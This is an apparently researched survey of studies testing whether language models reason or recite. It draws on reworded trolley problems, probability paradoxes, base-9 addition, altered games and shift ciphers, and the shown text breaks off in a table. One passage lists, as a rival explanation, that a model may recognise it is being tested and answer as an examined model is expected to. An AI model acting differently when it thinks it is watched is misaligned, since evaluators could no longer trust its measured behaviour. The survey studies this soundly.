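# What Changed Answers on Reworded Problems Show About How a Language Model Decides

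## What a change in answers can and cannot show

A large language model is a computer program that answers or continues a piece of text, one word or part of a word at a time. Researchers who want to know how such a model decides often give it short problems from psychology and philosophy, because many studies have already recorded how people answer them. Models often change their answer when a well-known problem is reworded. Some researchers take this as a sign that the model is reciting instead of reasoning, while others take it as a sign of a bias or a moral stance.

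In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which sends it onto a side track where it will kill one. Himmelreich (2026) put the problem to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in several wordings in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* When the prompt only named the problem and included the question "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes in 14% of 100 responses. When the prompt described the scene instead of naming it, GPT-4o answered yes every time.

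Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had used the name-only prompt in an earlier study. They got more yes answers from a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers) than from GPT-4o, and took the difference as evidence of a shift in ethical stance. Himmelreich looked at the 86% of GPT-4o's responses that were not yes. GPT-4o said no in about 17% of all responses and refused or gave no clear answer in 69%, so it usually took no clear stance. When the question became "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", 99% of the answers were yes. Himmelreich attributes the low rate of yes answers to safety refusals triggered by the request for advice. That probably explains most of the result, but the prompt that described the scene also asked for advice, and it got a yes every time. The refusals seem to require both the request for advice and a prompt that gives only the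 problem's name.

### Why a language model is an unusual test subject

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next word in a vast amount of internet text, then adjust it in a shorter phase to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The internet text ranges from news articles to computer code, according to *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). It is also likely to include famous psychology experiments, with their exact wordings, their results and explanations of which answer is the well-known mistake. A psychologist would probably discard a volunteer's data after learning that the volunteer had read the paper on the experiment beforehand. Language models have normally had some earlier exposure, and outsiders can seldom check it. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how gain and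 loss wordings affect choices, states that the researchers could not test whether any model had seen the scenarios.

Researchers compare canonical items with novel ones. A canonical item is a test problem in its published, widely reproduced wording. A novel item keeps the same structure but changes the words, names, numbers or setting. A familiarity effect is a difference in answers that occurs because one kind of item or task appeared more often in the training text.

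Exposure might also pass on the mistakes that the literature describes. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They showed GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, an open model, the abstracts of three analyses that put the weight of a loss at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times that of an equal gain. The models then accepted or rejected coin-toss bets. The more loss aversion the abstract reported, the more the models' choices showed. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers on bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies. Their experiment supports this only indirectly. The prompt contained both the abstract and an instruction to use only the information provided, so the models were arguably doing as they were told. The experiment did not test whether the same papers have that effect when they are among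 billions of other pages in a model's training data.

### Five claims of rising strength

A shift in answers, or the lack of one, can serve as evidence for quite different conclusions:

1. The model gave this answer to this item.
2. The model answers this way across wordings of the item.
3. The model has a bias.
4. A particular process produces the answers.
5. The model has coherent preferences.

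The claims appear in order of how much evidence they require. They do not always build on one another, since a model could have coherent preferences without anyone knowing the process behind them.

Asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers is enough to establish how it responds to that question. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* with Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of running text. Jev chose the right answer in all 500 responses to a famous probability problem and the wrong answer in all 500 responses to an edited version that depends on the same rule. The thousand responses are a lot of evidence about these two prompts, but for any wider claim the sample size is two. The 500 wrong answers establish only an item-specific response, which is an answer that belongs to one problem or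 wording and does not carry over to others with the same structure.

Testing a couple of rephrasings isn't enough to show that a model's answers agree across wordings. In a variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Himmelreich gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, four versions of the question. Three asked whether the user should push, and the model said yes in 7%, 0% and 0% of responses. From those three alone, the model would have seemed firmly against pushing. The other version asked whether pushing is morally permissible, and the model said yes in 92% of responses.

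A bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm that appears across many items and is caused by a feature that the norm says should not matter. The norm in Jev's case is the rule of probability that two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios to test it and collected 15,000 responses. Jev broke the rule in 54% of the responses, but eleven scenarios drew only right answers and nine drew only wrong ones, so the average should not be read as a moderate, general bias. Calling this a bias would require finding the feature that separates the nine from the eleven. The order of the answer options is a better candidate for a source of bias, since order plainly should not matter. Accuracy averaged 40% when the combined event came first and 52% when it came second. However, in two scenarios accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%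 depending on the order, and if both moved in the same direction as the average, they alone would account for about half of that gap.

Claims about how a model decides are harder to support, because different processes can give the same answer. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. Toss n ends the game with probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected winnings, and the total is infinite. People nevertheless offer only small sums to play. Most of the models' bids resembled this human caution: at the more random of two settings, 26 of the 28 made finite bids, and the median was $10. Huang and colleagues then capped the game at 20 tosses, which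 makes the expected value $21, and classed 26 of the 28 models as making bids that track that figure. A cautious person would offer no more, and perhaps less, once the largest prizes were gone. Many of the models must have offered more for the capped game than for the full one, although the capped game never pays more. Their low bids in the original game therefore probably did not come from a stable aversion to risk.

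The same bids are evidence against coherent preferences, meaning choices that fit one ordering of outcomes even when the outcomes, wording and question format change. A test of coherence therefore needs many comparisons. It also requires the model to recognize the same decision problem under different descriptions and ignore details that do not affect the choice, a requirement that *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) sets out for small models. The paper also cites recent evaluations in which the most advanced models were imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers. A model can be fairly coherent on average and still be incoherent about one famous gamble, as in the capped game.

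### Rival explanations of a shift

When a model does well on a canonical item and badly on a novel one, or just answers the two differently, there are at least seven possible explanations. More than one may apply to the same result.

- Recall of the item. The training text contained the canonical item with its answer, and the model reproduces that answer; for the novel item it has nothing to reproduce.
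- Unequal difficulty. The reworded item takes more steps or finer distinctions, so that any solver would do worse on it. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, left their version of one paradox out of a comparison for exactly this reason.
- An auxiliary demand, meaning a skill that a test requires but that its designers did not set out to measure. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argue that GPT-4 did badly on certain analogies because the changed items called for counting.
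- Output probability, which is how likely the text of an answer is as ordinary language, whether or not it is correct. McCoy and colleagues found models more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood has no bearing on what is right.
- A different question. The rewording changed something that matters to the decision, so a different answer may be perfectly reasonable.
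- Recognition of the test. Something in the wording identifies the text as an experiment, and the answer follows what such experiments usually report or what a model under examination ought to say.
- Sampling noise. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two sets of responses to the same prompt will differ somewhat.

Researchers can easily miss that rewording a problem has changed the question, because whoever writes the new version has already decided which features matter. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) moved the trolley problem to an airport. An air traffic controller has cleared a light aircraft with one person aboard for an emergency landing. A plane carrying five then asks to land too, and there is only one runway. GPT-4o chose to turn the trolley in 100% of responses, but let the five land in only 75.2%. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model, the share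 choosing to save the five fell from 100% to 45.6%, while for Aya-23, another open model, it rose from 30.4% to 100%. *R.U.Psycho?* describes the airport version as equivalent and the models as inconsistent. But the controller has to revoke a permission already given, while the worker on the side track was promised nothing, and many people would think this difference matters. The same doubt applies to GPT-4o-mini's answers on the footbridge problem, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do.

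Simple noise is the easiest of these explanations to rule out. With 100 responses, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points, and a move from 14% to 100% is far outside it. Change over time is harder to rule out. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same name-only trolley prompt on two dates nine days apart. It answered yes in 30% of 1,000 responses on the first date and 14% of 100 responses on the second. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. OpenAI's interface showed the same model version both times, so the most likely cause is a change in the software around the model, such as a safety filter. An experimenter who collected the canonical responses one week and the novel ones the next could mistake such a change for an effect of wording.

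### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced a version of this problem. They handle it by separating competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies it to machines. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, yet they stare measurably longer at an object floating with nothing under it than at one resting on a surface. They do expect unsupported objects to fall, but poor control of their hands may keep that expectation from showing.

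Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that a subject lacks an ability. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak English, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone thinks the experiment made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, because it ruled out the most obvious other explanation.

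Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in language models. In one of their problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The experimenter can have the model write out its answer, or can check whether it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Across several kinds of task, methods with fewer auxiliary demands, such as comparing probabilities, gave higher scores, and the gap was wider for smaller models and those with less training. Hu and Frank add that a test with fewer such demands is purer but not necessarily easier. Putting a sum in a story changes what else the solver has to do but can leave the arithmetic just as hard, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself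 harder.

So a model that fails a novel item may still have the capacity in question. Success on a canonical item doesn't establish that capacity either, since people and machines can give the same answers for different reasons. Talk of competence also assumes that something stable underlies a model's answers, which Himmelreich treats as a hypothesis to test. A rival hypothesis is that a model constructs each answer afresh from the context and has no standing disposition for a better prompt to uncover. Himmelreich's data do not show which hypothesis is right, and answers alone may never show it.

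### Weighing a result

Most results fit several explanations, so it helps little to ask whether a result is consistent with the one a researcher favours. A result supports a claim to the degree that it is more probable under that claim than under its rivals. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the rival is true)

To get the odds we should now give the claim, we multiply the odds we gave it before by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

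Suppose a model solves a canonical item but does worse on a novel twin. It may have recalled the first answer, or it may have a general procedure for such problems and the twin happens to be harder. As an illustration, suppose the probability of a drop is 0.9 if the model relied on recall and 0.5 if it has a general procedure and the twin is harder. The drop is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely under recall, so someone who began with even odds should now give recall a probability of about 64%. The same drop is stronger evidence of recall if the experimenter has matched the difficulty of the two items, for instance by checking that people find them equally hard. A general procedure would then seldom produce a drop, say with probability 0.1, so the ratio rises to 9 and the probability of recall to 90%.

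Drops are not the only informative results. The table extends the same illustration to scores that stay the same or go up.

| Score on the novel item | Recall | General procedure, harder item | General procedure, matched item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Stays the same | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Rises | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An unchanged score on the matched item favours the general procedure over recitation by 0.80/0.08, or 10 to 1, and a rise favours it by 5 to 1. On the harder item, the ratios are more than 5 to 1 for an unchanged score and 2.5 to 1 for a rise. A drop on a twin that is harder than the original is therefore weak evidence that the model recites, but an unchanged or higher score is still fairly good evidence that it does more than recite.

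These figures assume that the disguise hides the source problem. Avena and colleagues gave disguised versions of famous probability paradoxes to eight models, each with and without written-out reasoning. Performance fell by over 20% on average from near-perfect scores on the originals, but the stronger models sometimes named the source problem anyway. If recall still works half the time after rewording, the probability of an unchanged score under recall rises from 0.08 to about 0.5, and the ratio falls from 10 to 1.6.

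An unchanged answer is different from an unchanged score and can support the opposite conclusion. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant hoping to win a car picks one of three doors. A host who knows where the car is opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. Avena and colleagues wrote a twin with a car and two sheep, in which the contestant wants one particular sheep, the "golden" one, and the host cannot tell the sheep apart. The host opens a door with an ordinary sheep. The companion paper, *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), works out the chances. If the contestant first picked the golden sheep (probability 1/3), the host had to reveal the ordinary one. Over all cases, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time. The probability that the first door hides the golden sheep is therefore (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, and the contestant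 should stay. Several models still answered "switch". A model that reproduces the famous solution would very probably give that answer, while a model that works through the new problem would give it only by mistake. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, again purely for illustration, the unchanged answer favours recall by a ratio of 8 to 1.

A likelihood ratio compares only the explanations someone has chosen to include. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychology experiments on language models, found that gain and loss wording had a larger effect with invented content than with the textbook version. If the model were recalling the textbook figure, the effect should have been larger with the textbook version, so the result is strong evidence against recall. But the model may have learned a general script for how framing experiments turn out, or it may have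 recognised that it was being tested. These two explanations predict the result about equally well, so the ratio between them is close to 1, and more results of the same kind would not change that.

More evidence helps only when it is independent. If four unrelated pairs of items each have a ratio of 1.8, the ratios multiply to about 10.5, which is slightly stronger evidence than one well-matched pair provides. If all four pairs make the twin harder in the same way, they are not independent, and their ratios cannot be multiplied. Another 500 responses to the same two prompts would add almost no evidence.

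## Familiar tasks under changed rules: addition in base 9

Changing the rule behind a whole task produces hundreds of new test items, while rewording a famous problem produces only one at a time. If the change affects every correct answer, an answer memorised under the old rule is always wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10.

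### How the test works

Wu and colleagues write a task as a function from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y, with w standing for the conditions that apply:

f_w : X → Y

For addition, the input is a sum such as 27 + 62, the output is the total, and the conditions w include the number base. The default conditions are those that writers usually assume, such as base 10. A counterfactual task keeps the procedure f but changes w, so the correct answers differ.

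In base 10, a column carries when its total reaches ten. For 27 + 62, the right column gives 7 + 2 = 9 and the left gives 2 + 6 = 8, so the answer is 89 and nothing carries. In base 9 the digits run only from 0 to 8, and a column carries when its total reaches nine:

1. In the right column, 7 + 2 makes nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the left column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
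3. The carried 1 stands alone in a third column, so the answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base 9.

The prompt describes the task, the input and the conditions. The model's answer is, roughly, the text it finds most probable given all three:

h(f, w, x) = the y with the highest P(y | description of f and x, description of w)

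The experimenter compares how often the model is right under the default conditions and under the changed ones. If the two versions are equally hard, a model with a general procedure should do about as well on both. Wu and colleagues attribute a lower score on the changed version to overfitting, meaning that the model's skill fits the usual conditions too closely to transfer.

A model could also fail because it has not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check to each task, a much simpler question about the same rule. For addition, the model has to give the next integer. In base 9 the number after 28 is 30, and a model that misses this is probably still counting in base 10. For each base, the check used 100 numbers ending in the highest digit, where finding the next number requires a carry, and 100 ending in 0, where it does not.

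Half the base-9 items on this check have the same answer in base 10 (the number after 30 is 31 in both), so a model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would still score 50%. GPT-4 scored 90%, so it correctly answered at least 80 of the 100 items whose answers differ between the bases. Claude 1.3, an early model from Anthropic, scored 47.5%, and Google's PaLM-2 scored 53.5%. Those two may not have understood the rule at all, and if so, their failures at base-9 addition are not evidence of how they add.

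### GPT-4's scores in 2023

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude, PaLM-2 and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4, the strongest of the four, did worse under the changed rule in all 11 tasks. The table shows its scores on seven of them, using the March 2023 version and a prompt that told it to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule (%) | Changed rule (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
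|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a Python program returns | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
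| Completing a set in the card game SET | Numbers on the cards must be mixed | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | Another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

The other four tasks were writing Python programs, finding the subject and verb in English sentences with a changed word order, writing code that draws objects upside down or sideways, and fingering chords on a retuned guitar or ukulele.

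Most of GPT-4's scores under changed rules are above chance, but two in the table are not. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal in 53.6% of 400 cases. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would give 50%, and 53.6% is too close to 50% to count as an ability. GPT-4 placed the objects correctly in 9% of the rooms, while guessing would do so in about 17%.

GPT-4 did better when the changed rules were more common. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while bases 9 and 11 are rare. Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Other tasks showed the same pattern. Among the changed compass directions, GPT-4 did best when only north and south were swapped, which matches the upside-down axes of some plotting software. Among the changed guitar tunings, it did best with drop-D, the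 most popular alternative.

Scores under the usual and changed rules also rose and fell together. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's score fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. In SET, finding one missing card was easier under both rules than finding two or three. Wu and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that some of the reasoning transfers, and conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

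They also attribute the slower fall in base 10 to memorisation, since longer sums should be no harder for a model that has memorised the answers. That seems doubtful, because there are 8,100 possible sums of two two-digit numbers but 81 million of two four-digit numbers, far too many for GPT-4 to have seen most of them. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes per column in base 10, so extra columns lowered its score less. If mistakes in different columns are independent, doubling the number of columns should square the score. For base 9 this predicts 0.386² = 14.9%, close to the 14.6% that GPT-4 got.

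Telling GPT-4 to think step by step usually helped. It raised the score from 23.4% to 38.6% in base 9 and from 21% to 61% in the altered card game, but lowered it from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8. Wu and colleagues suggest that such drops may occur because the instruction makes an easy problem look hard, or because the model has memorised answers it cannot derive.

### What the drop is evidence of

Wu and colleagues used only base-9 sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers. A model that could only recite base-10 sums would therefore have scored zero, so GPT-4's score of 38.6% is good evidence against pure recitation. The drop from 98.2% in base 10 would be equally good evidence against a fully general procedure if base-9 sums were no harder than base-10 sums.

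Tasks with changed rules may be harder than the familiar versions. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. They point out that base 11 has an extra digit to handle and that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. A similar problem arises with melodies. Someone who remembers a tune as a pattern of steps can find a note equally well in any key, but someone who remembers it in the usual key must recall the note and then convert it. Wu and colleagues answer that relying on this conversion may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key.

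The card game is also harder under its changed rule. In ordinary SET, any two cards determine the third. When the numbers have to be mixed, either of two cards would complete the set, so there is more to search for.

The base-9 and base-10 sums also differed in how often they required a carry. The base-9 test included only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, which happens only when the base-9 sum involves a carry. The base-10 sums had no such filter, and about a quarter of random two-digit sums need no carry. This difference can explain very little of the gap, because GPT-4 missed only 1.8% of the base-10 sums. Even if all its mistakes fell on sums with a carry, it got more than 97% of those right. Misunderstanding the rule does not explain the gap either. If GPT-4 handled each base-9 carry correctly 80% of the time, as the comprehension check suggests, it should have got about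 64% of the sums with two carries right.

Comparing one unusual base with another controls for difficulty better than comparing base 9 with base 10. Base 8 needs about as much carrying as base 9, and base 16 adds six new digits, yet GPT-4 did much better in both than in base 9 when it answered without writing out steps. Difficulty alone is unlikely to produce that pattern, so it is strong evidence of a familiarity effect. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 had memorised sums in the familiar bases or had a more practised procedure for adding in them.

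Other errors make a model look more general than it is. Wu and colleagues note that they cannot know how often a changed condition appears in the training text. They also suspect that some tasks allow a shortcut. In the logic task, for example, a rewritten premise might replace "dogs" with "headphones". A model could change the word back, recall the original problem and answer that, which may be why GPT-4 did so well on the task.

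Another way to hold difficulty fixed is to keep the same sums and change how much help the model gets. Wu and colleagues put worked examples of base-9 addition before the question, and GPT-4's score rose from 38.6% with no examples to 67.0% with two and 88.4% with sixteen. In base 8 it reached 99.9%, the same as in base 10. Sixteen two-digit sums contain only 32 column additions, while base 9 has 81 pairs of digits, so GPT-4 could not have copied all its answers from the examples. It must already have had most of a general procedure but failed to use it without help, which is a failure of performance more than of competence. Wu and colleagues stress that the gains were levelling off and that base 9 still trailed base 10 by about 11 points.

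### People also falter on unfamiliar material

If people also do worse when familiar content disappears, a drop in a model's accuracy can hardly show that it is reciting. The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to find out whether the rule is true. The correct cards are D and 7, but most people choose the 3 over the 7, even though a D behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could.

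The same structure is much easier to reason about when the rule is familiar. Suppose the cards stand for people in a bar, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people reason better when a problem's subject matter supports the right inference.

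Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and several language models three kinds of logic problem, all newly written so the models could not have memorised them. The easiest kind began with a false premise, such as puddles being bigger than seas, and offered two conclusions. Neither people nor models showed a significant content effect on these problems. The second kind asked whether an argument was valid, and both groups tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The third was the Wason task, on which people did no better than chance overall and most of the models were more accurate. Like people, the models generally did better with realistic rules.

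*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that later studies have found content effects in models on more kinds of logical inference, and that the mechanisms remain poorly understood.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people can generalise to new conditions but may need time to do it, so a low score under time pressure would not show a lack of competence. Data from Lampinen and colleagues partly support this. People who took longer on the Wason task were more accurate, but mainly on the realistic rules. Lampinen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which even academic mathematicians got less than half of the arbitrary versions right, which a lack of training in logic can hardly explain.

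Wu and colleagues also reply that human performance is not their standard. An ideal system would apply its reasoning to new conditions whether or not people can. That is a fair goal for engineers, but a drop in accuracy still doesn't show that a system is reciting. Mathematicians who fail the card version are not reciting, so a system that reasons can still show a large drop. The results do support the weaker claim that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how familiar the conditions were.

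The comparison with people has limits too. The drinking version of the Wason task asks whether people are breaking a rule, while the letter version asks whether a statement is false, and this change in the question may explain some of the difference in performance. Base-9 addition also seems unlike the Wason task, because someone who understands carrying and has pencil and paper would probably get most two-digit sums right. Wu and colleagues, however, offer this kind of claim about people only as a hypothesis.

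### Altered tables and rules

By 2026 the gap had closed on some simple tasks of this kind. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) took a database of footballers, clubs and countries and made a second version with false entries, such as wrong capitals and birth dates. They wrote 214 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair for each version. They told the models to use only the tables provided, without saying that any of the data were false. When the answer was in a single row, GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did equally well on both versions.

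The gap returned as the questions needed more steps. It was about 10 percentage points when the model had to link several tables, and about 19 (14 of 74 questions) when it also had to sort, count or compare entries over time. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did better on the hardest questions, scoring 94.6% on the true data and 89.2% on the false. That difference is only four questions and could be due to chance.

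The questions in each pair are closer in difficulty than addition in base 9 and base 10, because they require the same steps. Wang and Liu also read the explanations behind changed answers and found that the models often cited real-world facts instead of the table entries. The drop is therefore fairly good evidence of recall. But the models recalled facts rather than a procedure, and they may have been able to sort and count. The prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the result may also understate what the models can do.

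Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, changed the rules of mathematics problems and tested two small Qwen2.5 models that they had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, and the model had to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model answered 1, which is correct under the ordinary rule.

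Chen and colleagues call this definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. The answer of 1 is good evidence of recitation, but they present only a few such examples, do not say how common they were, and did not include a comprehension check. Some of the altered problems can also be read differently. One defines speed as time divided by distance and expects the answer "1/60 km/h", although time divided by distance gives hours per kilometre. A model that answers 60 km/h may have treated the strange definition as a mistake.

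The study also cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the problem, because it gives no scores on the altered problems from before that training. Some evidence suggests that such training can help. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models on questions about short computer programs, and the models also improved on unfamiliar program structures and word problems. Training the models to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions did not carry over to these other problems.

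Vashishtha and colleagues object to calling tasks like base-9 addition counterfactual. In the theory of causation, a counterfactual question requires the solver to infer something hidden from what actually happened. For example, suppose a program that uses a secret number returned −1 for an input of 1. To say what it would have returned for an input of 3, the solver must first work out what the secret number could be. If the question reveals the number, the solver only has to run the program with the new input. Recent models did well when the number was revealed, but o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, scored 25–40% lower when it was hidden. Hiding the number adds a step to the problem, so the drop is not a sign of recitation.

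None of these studies repeated the base-9 test on a current reasoning model. Such a model should have little trouble with two-digit sums in base 9, because it writes out its working by default and GPT-4 got most of them right after seeing a few worked examples.

### Altered games

Unlike sums, many decisions have no right answer. A researcher can still change the features that should matter to a choice and those that should not, and see which changes affect the choice. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) did this with two familiar games in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested models including several versions of Claude Sonnet up to Sonnet 4, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large.

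The first game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, played for 16 rounds. If both players cooperate, each gets 4 points, and if both defect, each gets 2. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 1. In a single round, defecting always scores more, but over many rounds two players who keep cooperating score twice as much as two who keep defecting.

One altered version kept these payoffs but renamed the moves "stag" and "hare", after another well-known game, the Stag Hunt. The new names should not change anyone's choice. The stronger models stayed largely stable, while Mistral Large became more erratic. This suggests that the stronger models were not basing their decisions on the familiar words "cooperate" and "defect".

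Another version used the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, in which both players do best if they both cooperate, but defecting is safer. Many models cooperated more. Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained cautious, which Georgousis and colleagues count as a failure to exploit the new payoffs. But defecting is reasonable for a player who expects the other to defect. These two models had also tended to defect in the original game, so they may have carried over that tendency, or they may have taken the new payoffs into account and expected the other player to defect.

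The second game was Rock–Paper–Scissors, where the best way to avoid being predictable is to play each move a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper. Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. The expected payoff of each move is then:

- rock: s − 3p
- paper: 3r − s
- scissors: p − r

A player can avoid being exploited only by making all three equal to zero. This gives r = p = 1/5 and s = 3/5, so the best mix plays scissors 60% of the time, even though scissors isn't part of the tripled pairing. Many of the models played each move about a third of the time. Against such a player, always choosing paper would gain two thirds of a point per round on average.

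Georgousis and colleagues also point to total scores near zero, but these are weak evidence, because two perfect players would average zero as well. The move frequencies are better evidence. Many of the models played each move about a third of the time, as a model that had memorised that strategy would. But a model that tried and failed to work out the new mix might do the same, since the altered game requires algebra and the original requires only a well-known fact.

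## Ciphers whose correct answers are likely or unlikely sentences

Addition in base 9 changes a rule in a familiar procedure. An experimenter can also keep the rule and change only how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. McCoy and colleagues tried both kinds of change on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because training mainly consists of predicting the next word of internet text, they expected a model to be more accurate when the task is common in that text, when the correct answer is a likely string of words and, to a smaller degree, when the input is likely. They expected this even when a rule determines the answer, so that likelihood should make no difference.

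McCoy and colleagues predict that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. For most tests, they therefore used plain prompts that did not ask for written-out steps. This lowered the scores on both sides of each comparison.

### Thirteen letters back

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". People on internet forums use this shift to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. Decoding works the same way for both shifts. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

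McCoy and colleagues then encoded 100 sentences from a news site with every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 decoded 82% of them at a shift of 1, 76% at 3 and 50% at 13, but less than 3% at every other shift. Those are also the three most common shifts online. A shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example, and Julius Caesar used 3. GPT-4 scored only 2% at a shift of 2, which can hardly be harder than both 1 and 3. Frequency explains the order of the three high scores less well, because 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text they counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents.

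To vary how likely the answer was without changing the task, the experimenters kept the shift at 13 and prepared three sets of sentences. The likely set came from the news site. For the middle set, a language model replaced some words with improbable but grammatical ones of the same length. For the unlikely set, the experimenters shuffled the words in those altered sentences, leaving only the first and last in place. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones.

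A single wrong letter makes the whole sentence count as wrong, so these percentages exaggerate the effect on each word. If a sentence has twelve words and mistakes in different words are independent, scores of 51% and 13% correspond to getting about 95% and 84% of the words right.

A drop in accuracy could have many causes, so McCoy and colleagues also tested for a particular mistake that models should make if they favor likely answers. They replaced one word in each likely sentence with a similarly spelled word that made little sense there, such as "owl" for "own" in "a bridge of their own". Both models restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the correct one. GPT-4 also turned "otters" into "others". If odd sentences were harder to decode, that would explain why the models make more mistakes on them, but not why the mistakes so often restore the ordinary sentence.

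### Reversed lists, swapped articles and temperatures

The same pattern appeared in other tasks. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Task | What differs | Common or likely (%) | Rare or unlikely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translating from Pig Latin | Answer | 83 | 28 |
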